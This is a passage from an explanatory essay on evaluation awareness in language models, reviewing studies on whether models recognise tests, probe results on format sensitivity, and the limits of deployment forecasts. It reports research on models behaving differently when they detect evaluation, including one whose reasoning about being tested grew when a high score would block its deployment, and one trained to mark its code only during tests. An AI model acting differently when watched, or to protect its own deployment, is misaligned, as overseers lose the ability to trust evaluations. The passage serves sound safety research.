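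Evidence that this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. In the o3 run, misbehaviour stayed frequent in many of the tests while the model reasoned more and more about how the tests worked.

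Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. A developer who assumed that models behave best only when they expect a grader would have predicted lower compliance in the grader condition than in the real one.

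### Whether this requires a self-model

A network could behave differently in tests without representing itself as being tested. Test questions look different from most users' messages, and the network may have learned to respond to that difference, much as the CoinRun agent learned to respond to the layout of its levels.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows how easily researchers can mistake a model's sensitivity to format for awareness that it is being evaluated. Earlier studies had trained linear probes to distinguish test questions from chat messages using a model's activations. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, then had another model rewrite ordinary user requests as exam questions. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests, and every item from a conversational test as real use, because it had learned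 to detect the format.

When Devbunova trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, it misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests. So the activations contain information beyond format, but not necessarily about being tested, because the conversational test items all came from one collection of dialogues, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

Larger models seem to use more than format to recognise tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted the reasons that small models gave for calling a prompt a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial-looking details made up over 90 per cent of the reasons. In models with around 12 billion, they made up about 60 per cent, while recalling a known test or working out the prompt's purpose made up about 35 per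 cent. The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer. Format still matters for much larger models, since GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it recognised tests mainly by obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

Recognising a test doesn't require privileged access. A model that works out the purpose of a prompt is drawing a conclusion about the prompt, which an outsider can also do. People tell tests from real conversations better than any of the 37 open models that Nayan and colleagues tried.

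Some results are harder to explain without information about the model itself. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model learns that a high score will prevent its deployment. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased during training in this version but not when a low score would prevent deployment, so the increase depended on what the result would mean for the model's own future. A self-model could produce this pattern, but so could a habit learned from stories about machines that avoid being switched off.

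*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports a more direct link, in which descriptions of a model were part of the training that made its tests misleading. The researchers first trained the model on documents stating that it writes a certain kind of annotation in its code during tests but not in normal use. After a second stage of training, the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. The researchers could still make it act as if deployed by adding a suitable vector to its activations, so access to its inner state partly made up for the misleading tests.

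The cause matters to a developer mainly because it determines the remedy. When Singh and Chaudhary rewrote prompts to look less like exams, the models reclassified 48 per cent of the prompts as real use. Changing the models' activations as well raised this to 70.5 per cent. These figures measure how the models classified the prompts, which may change without any change in how the models behave.

### Why field cases cannot isolate self-knowledge

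No company in these studies released two versions of a model that differed only in their self-models. GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-5.2 in many ways, and it was also deployed with different users and instructions. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. If forecasts are more or less accurate for a newer model, its self-model is only one of many possible reasons.

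Forecasts that people can check are also a biased sample. A company that predicts serious misbehaviour may retrain the model or withhold it, so nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The public tends to hear about failures that affect outsiders but may never hear about problems that a company anticipated and fixed.

The companies also choose what to measure and disclose. OpenAI made the forecasts, supplied the model that labelled the replies and controlled the data, which left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts by replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those using OpenAI's recent data. But outsiders could not have calculated either figure, because only OpenAI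 knows how often its models misbehaved in use.
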